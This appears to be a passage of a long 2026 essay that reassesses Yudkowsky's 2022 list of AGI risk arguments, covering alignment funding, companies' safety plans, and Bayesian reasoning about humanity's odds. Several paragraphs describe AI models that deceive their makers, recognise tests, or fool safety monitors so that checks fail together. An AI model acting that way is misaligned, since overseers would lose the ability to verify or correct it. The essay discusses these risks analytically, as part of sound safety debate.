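Word *i* is still chosen with probability *pᵢ*, so readers notice nothing. But anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that those for the chosen words are suspiciously high.

Aaronson says in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025) that OpenAI never used the watermark, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind has since released something very similar. Watermarking does nothing to stop an AI from deceiving its makers, though most people would call this a success. A talented newcomer found a problem with a clean answer, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

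Aaronson has also looked for deeper problems and found them hard to state. He wrote in 2024 that requests to formalise vague ideas are very common, while precise conjectures that a mathematician could try to prove are much rarer. He plans to find more such conjectures. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz co-founded, lists a grant of $1.65 million over three years for his research at the University of Texas at Austin. Aaronson wants his group to act partly as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers who run into problems in theoretical computer science. That role only requires someone else to notice a problem and bring it to him.

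Theorists might be more useful in alignment than elsewhere in AI, because a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. When OpenAI was recruiting Aaronson, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and others told him that "we tried it and it worked" isn't good enough for safety.

### People who came early

Christiano also came from quantum computing. As an undergraduate he wrote a paper with Aaronson on quantum money, and during his doctorate he worked on AI safety part-time before switching to it full-time. He was young, interested and well read, so Yudkowsky can say he fits the concession in item 40.

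His career is still good evidence that ideas can transfer. Complexity theorists proved decades ago that a weak computer can check a far more powerful one's answers to very hard problems by asking it a series of unpredictable questions. Aaronson gives Christiano much of the credit for bringing this way of thinking into alignment, for example in the method where AIs debate before a weaker judge. Eric Neyman later made a similar move, joining ARC after a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia.

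More students can now take this path. Windows on Theory (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, has been publishing notes from Harvard's autumn course on AI alignment. One of the student note-takers, a second-year student of computer science and statistics, is already researching how well models resist attacks.

### Grants

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Aaronson belonged to, made the first large attempt to pay newcomers to work on alignment. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million, and said that applicants needed no experience in the field. OpenAI broke up the team the following May. Individual recipients have published papers, but nobody seems to have assessed what the programme as a whole achieved.

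The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further with its Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had experts review the results. It funded 60 of them, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range of awards as £50,000 to £1 million.

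Yudkowsky doubts that outsiders know where the real difficulties are. One way to address this is to tell them, as AISI did when it published a list of research areas it wanted to fund, concentrating on ones it thought the AI safety community underrates. The list helps if AISI chose the right areas, but otherwise it sends outsiders who follow it to the wrong problems.

Several of the recipients are legible geniuses. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both leading economists, are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems well behaved, and whether making an AI forget things could help control it. Eva Silverstein of Stanford is a string theorist, so at least one of the people Yudkowsky wanted in item 43 is now working on alignment. She and Surya Ganguli are developing a training method based on the conservation of energy. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling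 downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will stop in. In their method there is no friction, so the ball keeps moving, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each place. Silverstein and Ganguli hope this will make it easier to steer training away from misaligned results.

The fund also supports LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Bengio was in his sixties by then, so Yudkowsky's concession about young talent doesn't cover him. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero tries to train the checker to be as little like an agent as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. Yudkowsky would probably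 ask how a safe system stops somebody else from building a dangerous one.

These projects are too new to settle the argument. The first grants from the Alignment Project are ten months old, and AISI's announcement describes only what the recipients plan to do. The programme may not last. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer. The project's website now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but that AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

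Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, argues that paying outsiders could help even if none of them is Yudkowsky's equal. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he says that safety teams at AI companies explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations might find the ones that work. He used to think nearly all the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, and now calls that "a bad take". But he also thinks no single approach to alignment is very likely to work. OpenAI seems to accept some of this, since its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for AISI's fund to support ideas from outside the leading companies.

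### Towards a billion dollars

Much more money is on its way. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* puts available safety grants at about $200 million, though the company serves grant applicants and so has a reason to make the sum sound large. If funders gave that much every year, grants alone would reach Yudkowsky's billion in five years. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Manifund expects an unprecedented amount from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's new foundation. Manifund, which runs a funding platform, held an essay contest partly to find out how to spend it.

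Publication and hiring rates can't show whether the money produces progress or noise. According to Granted AI, the first results of Anthropic's fellowship are remarkable because over 80% of the fellows wrote publishable papers and more than 40% then joined Anthropic. If item 38 is right, a programme that made no progress could have the same results.

### What people have tried

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records only one comment on item 40: "Not sure (what have we tried?)". In 2022, people had tried very little. They have now tried small contests, grants of up to about £1 million and a two-year leave for a famous theorist, but none of these is the scheme in item 40. The ELK prize and AI Alignment Awards together paid out around $340,000, about 7% of what Yudkowsky imagined paying one genius. LawZero comes closest in scale, but Bengio set it up himself and didn't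 have to be paid to take an interest.

The people who came are also a poor sample of the people a funder might hire. Aaronson came because his readers happened to ask him and he was willing. There is no record of the famous mathematicians who ignored such invitations, or of most of the people who looked at the problem for a month and gave up. Contests publish their winners, but 141 of the 197 ELK proposals won nothing, and few of those entrants have described what happened next. The missing cases could include failures, which would support Yudkowsky's view, but also capable people whom a larger offer would have brought in.

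Few people have tried to fill the gaps. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) goes through the technical items one by one but skips the section on the field, because its author doesn't work in alignment and lacks the experience to dispute that section's claims.

AISI could test whether grants lead to better work by comparing the projects it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but didn't fund. In three years, reviewers who didn't know which applicants had received money could compare what the two groups had done since. The funded projects presumably looked better from the start, so AISI would learn more if it chose by lottery among the borderline cases in a future round. The two sides would also have to agree on what better work is.

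Yudkowsky would count a newcomer as successful if they noticed a lethal problem that nobody had pointed out, or fixed one in a way that survived his criticism. Christiano would also count someone who removed one known obstacle from a method that still had others. Shah, who wants obvious improvements in the next version of Gemini, would be pleased with a good engineer. Aaronson's watermark fails Yudkowsky's test completely. Thornley's theorems did at least impress Soares, who is hard to please.

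A newcomer who found a fatal flaw in a plan that a major AI company was relying on could satisfy all of them. The company could check the result, and it wouldn't matter whether the newcomer had needed $5 million to start looking.

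## The claim that there is no plan

Nobody can find a fatal flaw in a company's plan unless the company has one, and Yudkowsky says in item 42 of the 2022 list that there is no plan. Several AI companies have since published long documents about how they intend to make AGI safe. Whether those documents prove him wrong depends on what counts as a plan, and people use the word for at least four things:

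- A *written* plan is a public document that lists steps towards a safe outcome.
- A *defended* plan answers the serious objections that people have already raised.
- A *reliable* plan would probably work without much revision.
- An *adopted* plan has the commitment of the people who would have to carry it out.

A plan can be one of these without being the others. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon. The country had adopted a plan that it had hardly begun to write, since NASA didn't choose its method of getting there and back until July 1962.

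In the copy of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky asks for a public plan without gaping holes, so he wants one that is written down and defended. He probably wants it adopted too, because he scorns organisations that might produce "a pretend plan" to look better. But he doesn't seem to require that the plan be likely to work, since in item 43 he expects many of the worlds that have plans to die anyway.

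No plan written now can meet his condition that the plan should be decades old, so later events can only support or weaken the rest of the claim.

The hardest thing to judge is whether a plan is defended, and Yudkowsky makes that judgment himself. Under a fairer test, a plan has a hole when someone has published an objection that would defeat it if correct, and the plan's authors have neither answered the objection nor arranged any work that could settle it.

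### What people had written by 2022

Wentworth posted *The Plan* in December 2021, six months before Yudkowsky's list. He wanted to sort out the field's basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them, before AGI killed everyone. He gave this a better-than-even chance of working in time. If a public document like this counts as a plan, Yudkowsky was wrong to say there was none.

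Wentworth's plan had obvious gaps, and he later changed his approach. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he hopes to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably and find one that would make a good goal. He would then "retarget the search", which means putting that goal into whatever part of the AI looks for ways to achieve things. The next two steps on his list are an ellipsis and "Profit!", an old internet joke about plans with a missing middle.

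OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, described a plan to train AIs with human feedback, train AIs to help people evaluate other AIs' work, and eventually train AIs to do alignment research. It came out too late to count against what Yudkowsky had written in June, although Leike, who co-wrote it, had described the central idea in March.

Leike and his colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and warned that the least capable AI able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. That warning is very close to the flaw Yudkowsky would have pointed out. He claims in item 42 that organisations don't think about such things unless he yells at them. OpenAI's list of its own weaknesses is some evidence against this, though Leike and his colleagues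 had no doubt heard his arguments. Leike also published replies to common objections in December 2022.

DeepMind had written less about how its work was meant to lead to a solution. In May 2022 it advertised jobs in two teams. One studied how to avoid AIs that knowingly act against their designers' wishes, and the other studied how to get capable AIs to do what people want when people find it hard to know what they want. These descriptions name problems but give no steps towards solving them. Krakovna and Shah posted some high-level thoughts on the alignment team's strategy in March 2023.

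Also in August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a guide to more than twenty organisations and researchers. They said they wrote it because no good guide existed. A field with a shared plan would probably have had one already.

In mid-2022, people had written plans, but none was well defended, and none had been adopted by more than a single team or company. Yudkowsky overstated his case, but he was complaining about a real gap.

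### Whether a plan has to come first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted part of item 42 and rejected the rest. He thought no existing plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration. He said people intended to learn more if alignment turned out to be a real problem, and to improve their methods as they went. He thought a clearer plan would help if the problem was severe and arrived quickly. People would still have to adapt, but they would be much better off starting with a plan that looked workable on paper.

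Christiano agreed that nobody had a reliable plan, and he would have liked to see one defended. But he didn't think surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, and he doubted that Yudkowsky had an accurate picture of successful plans in the real world.

The wartime atomic bomb project is a good example of what he might mean. Physicists at Los Alamos planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. In 1944 they found that reactor-made plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons, so such a bomb would have fizzled. They dropped the design and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. A year later they successfully tested an implosion bomb.

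Yudkowsky could point out that the physicists discovered the fault by measuring small samples, long before anything depended on the bomb. How good an alignment plan has to be at the start therefore depends on how much people can learn before the first critical try, which is an older disagreement between him and Christiano.

### What the companies have published since

In July 2023 OpenAI turned its approach into a programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a person at alignment research, and then use huge amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

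To build that first AI, the team had to find a training method that works even on tasks people can't judge well, check that the resulting model was aligned, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Checking for alignment was probably the weakest step, because a model that had learned to deceive its makers might pass.

The team did get an interesting early result in December 2023, when it trained GPT-4 on examples labeled by a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than the model that had labeled the examples. The method worked much less well when GPT-4 had to learn which answers people prefer, which is closer to what OpenAI needed.

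Nobody found out whether the rest of the plan would work. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the planned four years, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. The plan had many technical risks, but it failed first because OpenAI didn't stick to it.

OpenAI's later documents are more general. The most useful record of them is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies. OpenAI now works from a set of principles, such as using several layers of defence and keeping humans in control. Its safety framework describes halting development of any model that reaches the highest danger level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI says it may adjust its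 requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is much more detailed. It considers an AI that performs at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. It divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and AIs, and concentrates on the first two.

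For misalignment they propose two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, partly by having AIs help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge alone. The second is to treat the model as a possible enemy, by limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Before using a model, the company would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model won't cause severe harm. The company could argue that the model isn't capable of such harm, or that monitoring would catch the model if it tried.

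The two kinds of argument are useful for different models. The argument from inability is simple, but it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. The company then has to rely on monitoring, which gets harder as the model gets better at noticing and fooling the monitors. The paper assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly, so each argument should visibly weaken before it fails. Yudkowsky would attack this assumption first, since he expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

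He would also ask what stops somebody else from building a dangerous AI, and a technical plan for one company's models can't address that. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to look for a single decisive act that stops everyone. In his view, aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow very quickly. This is a possible answer, but it depends on the careful developers being in or near the lead.

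Google DeepMind is still working along these lines, but it has become less willing to promise a pause. The Future of Life Institute compared versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities. In the first version, the company said that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if its safety measures weren't ready. In the second, it said only that it might do so. The third version and its April 2026 update contain no such commitment. In December 2025, the company's interpretability team also gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and now aims for partial understanding that helps with practical tasks.

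Anthropic's plan is spread across several documents. In 2023 it described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment might be, and listed six lines of research. In 2025 Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed relying on continuous testing with many overlapping safety measures, which he called "bumpers". If five independent tests each miss a problem 20% of the time, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But an AI that has learned to recognise tests might fool all five for the same reason, which could bring the rate much closer to one in five.

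Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers what the company will do if its safety measures fall behind. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

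Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, early in 2026. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that strict measures by one company could be counterproductive if the others carried on. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is the weakest part of the policy, because two equally advanced companies with the same rule would not have to delay.

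Outsiders disagreed about the change. GovAI thought that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because if the new policy describes Anthropic's intentions more accurately, the old one was never as firmly adopted as it looked.

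In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, includes rules for outside reviewers. A revision in April had given more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the trust can ask for outside reviews and has to approve the reviewers. Yudkowsky asked for a plan that isn't secret, and most of Anthropic's is public. Anthropic says it leaves some things out of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust can read the complete version.

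The goals on the roadmap are specific enough that Anthropic could fail to meet them. One was to build an automated system that finds ways round the filters on chemical and biological weapons information at least as well as the hundreds of people who compete for the company's bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early. This is an achievement, but it protects against misuse and doesn't help to align an AI. Another goal was to launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects. Anthropic met it by choosing two projects and starting work on them, so completing a goal doesn't always mean solving a problem.

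At the end of November 2026, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause shows more commitment than many of Anthropic's critics expected after version 3.0. But a company that stops releasing models can still train stronger ones and use them internally, and the disaster Yudkowsky describes doesn't require a public release.

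### Using AI to align AI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic share Leike's hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. This lets them leave the later steps of their plans unwritten for now.

The obvious objection is that this is circular. People want the AI's help because they can't align powerful AIs, but they can't trust the help unless they have aligned the AI that gives it. Defenders of the approach reply that there is a range of ability in which an AI is good enough to be useful but weak enough for people to check and control. The plan works only if that range exists and is wide enough for AIs within it to do the alignment work needed.

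Christiano argued in 2022 that AIs would start suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes in a small way well before they could double the speed of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted Yudkowsky's point that this doesn't make the problem go away, because if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would. Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to produce a solution could also deceive the people checking it.

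AIs have now produced major mathematical proofs without overpowering anyone, so there is clearly a range of capability in which AI is useful for mathematics without being that dangerous. The range may be narrower for alignment, where people have no proof checker and AI models have so far been poor judges of which proposals are promising.

Speed matters as well, because the same AIs will make other AIs more capable. Suppose that solving alignment would take *W* years at today's pace, and that dangerous AI is *T* years away at today's pace. If AI help makes alignment research *b* times faster and capabilities research *a* times faster, alignment comes first only if

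*W* / *b* < *T* / *a*

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research needs 20 years (*W*) and dangerous AI is 5 years away (*T*). If AI makes alignment research five times faster and capabilities research twice as fast, alignment will take four years, but dangerous AI will arrive in two and a half. If governments or companies could hold capabilities research to today's pace, alignment would be finished a year before dangerous AI arrived. Even a very large speedup from AI may therefore not be enough unless someone also slows capabilities research or directs much more of AI's help to alignment than to capabilities.

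The doubling that Christiano wrote about may be close. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of capabilities progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. If the threshold has been met, people should soon be able to see whether alignment research is speeding up as much as capabilities research.

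### How outsiders rate the plans

The Future of Life Institute set a demanding standard for its July 2026 index. It wanted companies to publish credible, detailed agendas that were highly likely to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon. It also wanted them to say when they would halt development, how they would protect dangerous models from theft, and how they would stop insiders from using a superintelligence to seize political power.

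Seven outside experts graded the evidence. In the category for existential safety, which covers preparation for AIs that match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The reviewers concluded that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and had scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. The institute found no company that had published a numerical limit on the chance of losing control of its AI.

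The answer from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, closely fits item 42. The company told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published it.

The institute concluded that Google DeepMind has no strategy, even though the same index summarises the company's technical approach, because it was looking for something close to a reliable plan and the approach is mainly a research agenda. This test is stricter than Yudkowsky's in one respect, so a company could fail it and still have the kind of plan he asks for.

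Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a statement that the institute published with the results. Reviewers who were less worried might have given better grades. But the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause doesn't depend on the reviewers' outlook, because readers can compare the old policies with the new ones.

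Around June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the index, these offers apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The offers don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

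A more sympathetic account came from inside the field in April 2026. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is an essay in several parts by someone who helped write the blog post that first proposed responsible scaling policies. The first part describes "the plan" as the writer had understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop if their models reached certain danger levels.
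2. Build AIs that can do useful research, and find ways to align or control them that work at least up to that level.
3. Turn the AIs' work into technical and political solutions that make superintelligence go well.

The writer thinks the third step got the least effort because many people hoped they could "wing it". They assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future and that humans had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment alone. So they put people and money into Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for aligning and controlling current models.

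The writer says that the community largely carried out this plan, at least in the sense of putting great effort into each of these approaches, which makes it almost the reverse of a pretend plan. But it can't have been written down very clearly if a participant had to sketch it from their own understanding two years later. A commenter objected that this was the plan of the people around Constellation, the safety research centre, and not of the whole field. Other groups had been working to keep different plans possible.

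The second part of *Have we already lost?* says that the promises that were supposed to buy time now seem unlikely to hold, and that ambitious technical programmes, including ARC's work on ELK and the ideas that followed it, haven't produced major results. The writer also thinks that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic, so the field would suffer if Anthropic were wrong about something important. One commenter called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic. Others thought the description was plausible for technical work but wrong for policy.

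The writer still answers no to the question in the title. One reason is that improvised alignment of current models has gone rather better than expected. That supports Christiano's view of how plans work, since people made progress on something they had barely planned. The difficulty of buying time supports Yudkowsky, because it was predictable in 2024 that companies under commercial pressure might weaken voluntary promises, and the plan had only a weak answer to that problem. The alternative was for a careful company to be far enough ahead to have months to spare.

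### Plans that involve governments

Only governments can make every developer slow down, so some of the more complete plans are addressed to them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, spent about a year on *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the United States and China delays it until 2040.

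The campaign group ControlAI has written both a plan and criteria for plans of this kind. Its *Designing the DIP* says that a plan should solve the entire problem if people carry it out successfully. It criticises organisations that test AIs for dangerous abilities because their plans cover only part of the problem. The distinction between complete and partial plans is useful, although a plan can easily look complete by assuming that a government will do the hardest part.

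Yudkowsky's objection in item 4, that holding back only postpones the deadline, applies here too. A ten-year delay would have to come with a way to use that time to solve alignment.

Governments have agreed to something much more modest. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about AIs that surpass humans. Its commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

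Audits could make companies' plans more credible, since an outsider would check whether each company was following its plan. But confirming that a company did everything it promised doesn't show whether the promises were enough.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would warn one another about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or shared limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

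### The position in December 2026

The main candidates compare like this:

| Plan | Written? | Defended? | Reliable? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's technical approach | Yes | Partly, for its own models | No | By one company, with no promise to pause |
| Anthropic's policies | Yes, with some omissions | Partly, for its own models | No | By one company, with an exception for close races |
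| *AI 2040* | Yes | Partly, including the risk from other developers | Nobody knows | No |
| White House Accord | Yes | No | No | By six companies, voluntarily |
| Paris Call | Yes | No | No | By six countries and ten companies, voluntarily |

The claim that there is no written plan is now false. Yudkowsky could dismiss most of these documents as pretend plans, but that would be unfair to some of them. Google DeepMind's researchers describe specific ways their methods could fail and how they would respond, and Anthropic has delayed products that would have earned it money.

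Nobody has a reliable plan. The companies don't claim to have one, and they present their documents as research programmes and policies that they expect to revise. Item 42 doesn't require a plan to be reliable, and Christiano wouldn't expect it to be this early, so unreliability is the least damaging of the plans' shortcomings if there is still time to revise them. Anthropic's November announcement makes it less clear how much time is left.

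The more serious gap is that no plan is both defended and adopted. The companies have committed to plans that cover their own models but not what happens if a competitor is less careful. *AI 2040* deals with competitors, but the two governments it depends on haven't adopted it. Some of the right people have signed the accord and the Paris Call, but they have agreed to audits, tests and warnings, which would be only part of a plan for surviving superintelligence. On this reading of item 42, Yudkowsky is still right four and a half years later.

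A company could close some of the gap with little effort by publishing the strongest objections to its plan alongside its replies, and by saying which experimental results would make it stop. Leike and his colleagues did part of this in August 2022, when they listed ways their own approach might fail.

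## Inferring the odds of survival from how the field behaves

In item 43 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky takes the missing plan, together with the field's other failings, as evidence that humanity is going to die, because this is "not what a surviving world looks like". In the copy that MIRI hosts, he says that when someone in a surviving world warns that a lethal problem might appear later, others answer with a plan for solving it or a reason to think it won't happen. In our world, he says, others shrug and say that everyone will have to wait for experimental evidence.

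He is reasoning from how people behave to whether they will survive, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that kind of argument:

odds of survival after seeing a sign = odds before × P(sign | survival) / P(sign | doom)

Take the sign to be that, at this stage, nobody has adopted a good plan. Imagine someone who starts with even odds and thinks that 40% of surviving worlds and 90% of doomed ones lack a plan. For them, the chance of survival falls to about 31%. If they think 80% of surviving worlds lack one, it falls only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but they show which number matters most:

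| Surviving worlds that lack a plan | Doomed worlds that lack a plan | Chance of survival, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 47% |
| 40% | 90% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |

The lack of a plan lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 1% only if it is 99 times as common in doomed worlds as in surviving ones. So even if every doomed world lacks a plan, the inference works only if no more than about 1% of surviving worlds lack one too.

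Yudkowsky writes as if the ratio were that extreme, saying without qualification that surviving worlds have plans. But he doesn't need such a large ratio, because by item 43 he has given 36 other reasons to expect doom and so isn't starting from even odds. Someone who already puts survival at 10% needs a ratio of only 11 to lower that to 1%.

### Signs with a common cause

A pessimist might say that the missing plan is just one of many signs. Suppose there are five: no plan, few people working on the hard problems, poor judgement of research, wasted money, and little self-criticism. If all five were independent and each were as strong a sign as the missing plan in the 40% example, each would multiply the odds of doom by 2.25, and together they would multiply the odds by about 58. The probability of survival would fall from 50% to 1.7%.

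But if all five appear whenever a society fails to take AGI seriously, and never otherwise, then anyone who has noticed the missing plan could predict the other four. Seeing them would add no evidence, and the chance of survival would stay at 31%.

The five signs presumably amount to more than one independent piece of evidence but fewer than five, and Yudkowsky's own account implies that the number is closer to one. He thinks funders waste money because they can't judge research, and researchers work on easy problems because nobody can tell them from hard ones. To the extent that this inability to judge research explains the field's failings, they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

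### Where the likelihoods could come from

Nobody has observed another world that faced AGI, so nobody can count how many surviving worlds had plans. People can only estimate the percentages from judgement, a model of how survival happens, or other dangers in history.

Judgements differ widely. Christiano wrote, in a discussion under his reply to the list, that most worlds, surviving or not, lack the kind of plan Yudkowsky is asking about. If so, the ratio is close to 1. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* also thought that many surviving worlds don't have a plan.

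Another participant mentioned the Wright brothers, whose plan for flying worked even though it probably wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard. Someone answered that Yudkowsky accepts trial and error in most fields and objects to it only where the first serious error is fatal. That is a fair answer, and it means the percentages for ordinary inventions may not apply to AGI.

Christiano agreed that the best worlds would have many very good plans. He would give the best possible world a very low chance of doom even if alignment turned out to be impossible in principle. Whether a world without such plans is in serious trouble depends on how common they are. Suppose 5% of surviving worlds and 0.1% of doomed ones have excellent plans. Finding an excellent plan would then multiply the odds of survival by 50, but failing to find one would only reduce the chance of survival from 50% to about 49%.

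The comparison must also be between worlds at the same stage. Four years before it gets organised, a world that eventually survives may look much like ours does now. If two theories of the future predict exactly the same events up to today, those events aren't evidence for one over the other.

### Three historical comparisons

The atomic bomb project is the best historical example of what Yudkowsky wants. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. In a full report dated a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues also concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but they recommended more work because the argument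 was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

In this case, people answered a warning about a lethal problem with a reason it shouldn't happen, as item 43 says they should. But the atmosphere can't burn in this way, so humanity would have survived even if Teller had never asked. Careful calculations can also be wrong, as they were when American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The physicists expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

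Ozone depletion is a better example of a real danger that people dealt with. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The United States banned most spray cans containing the gases in 1978, but governments didn't agree on worldwide cuts until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

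Someone applying item 43 to ozone depletion in 1976 would have found that the world had no agreed plan, relied on a few chemists to point out the danger, and preferred to wait for more evidence. People still solved the problem, and they could wait because the damage appeared gradually and the ozone layer can recover. Yudkowsky expects no such second chance with AGI.

Covid is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that the pandemic lowered his confidence. The pandemic response had successes as well as failures. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, far faster than any vaccine before 2020.

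Covid also provides only weak support for treating written plans as a sign of survival. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. More than a million Americans then died of Covid. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had far fewer deaths per person, though it had the advantage of being remote.

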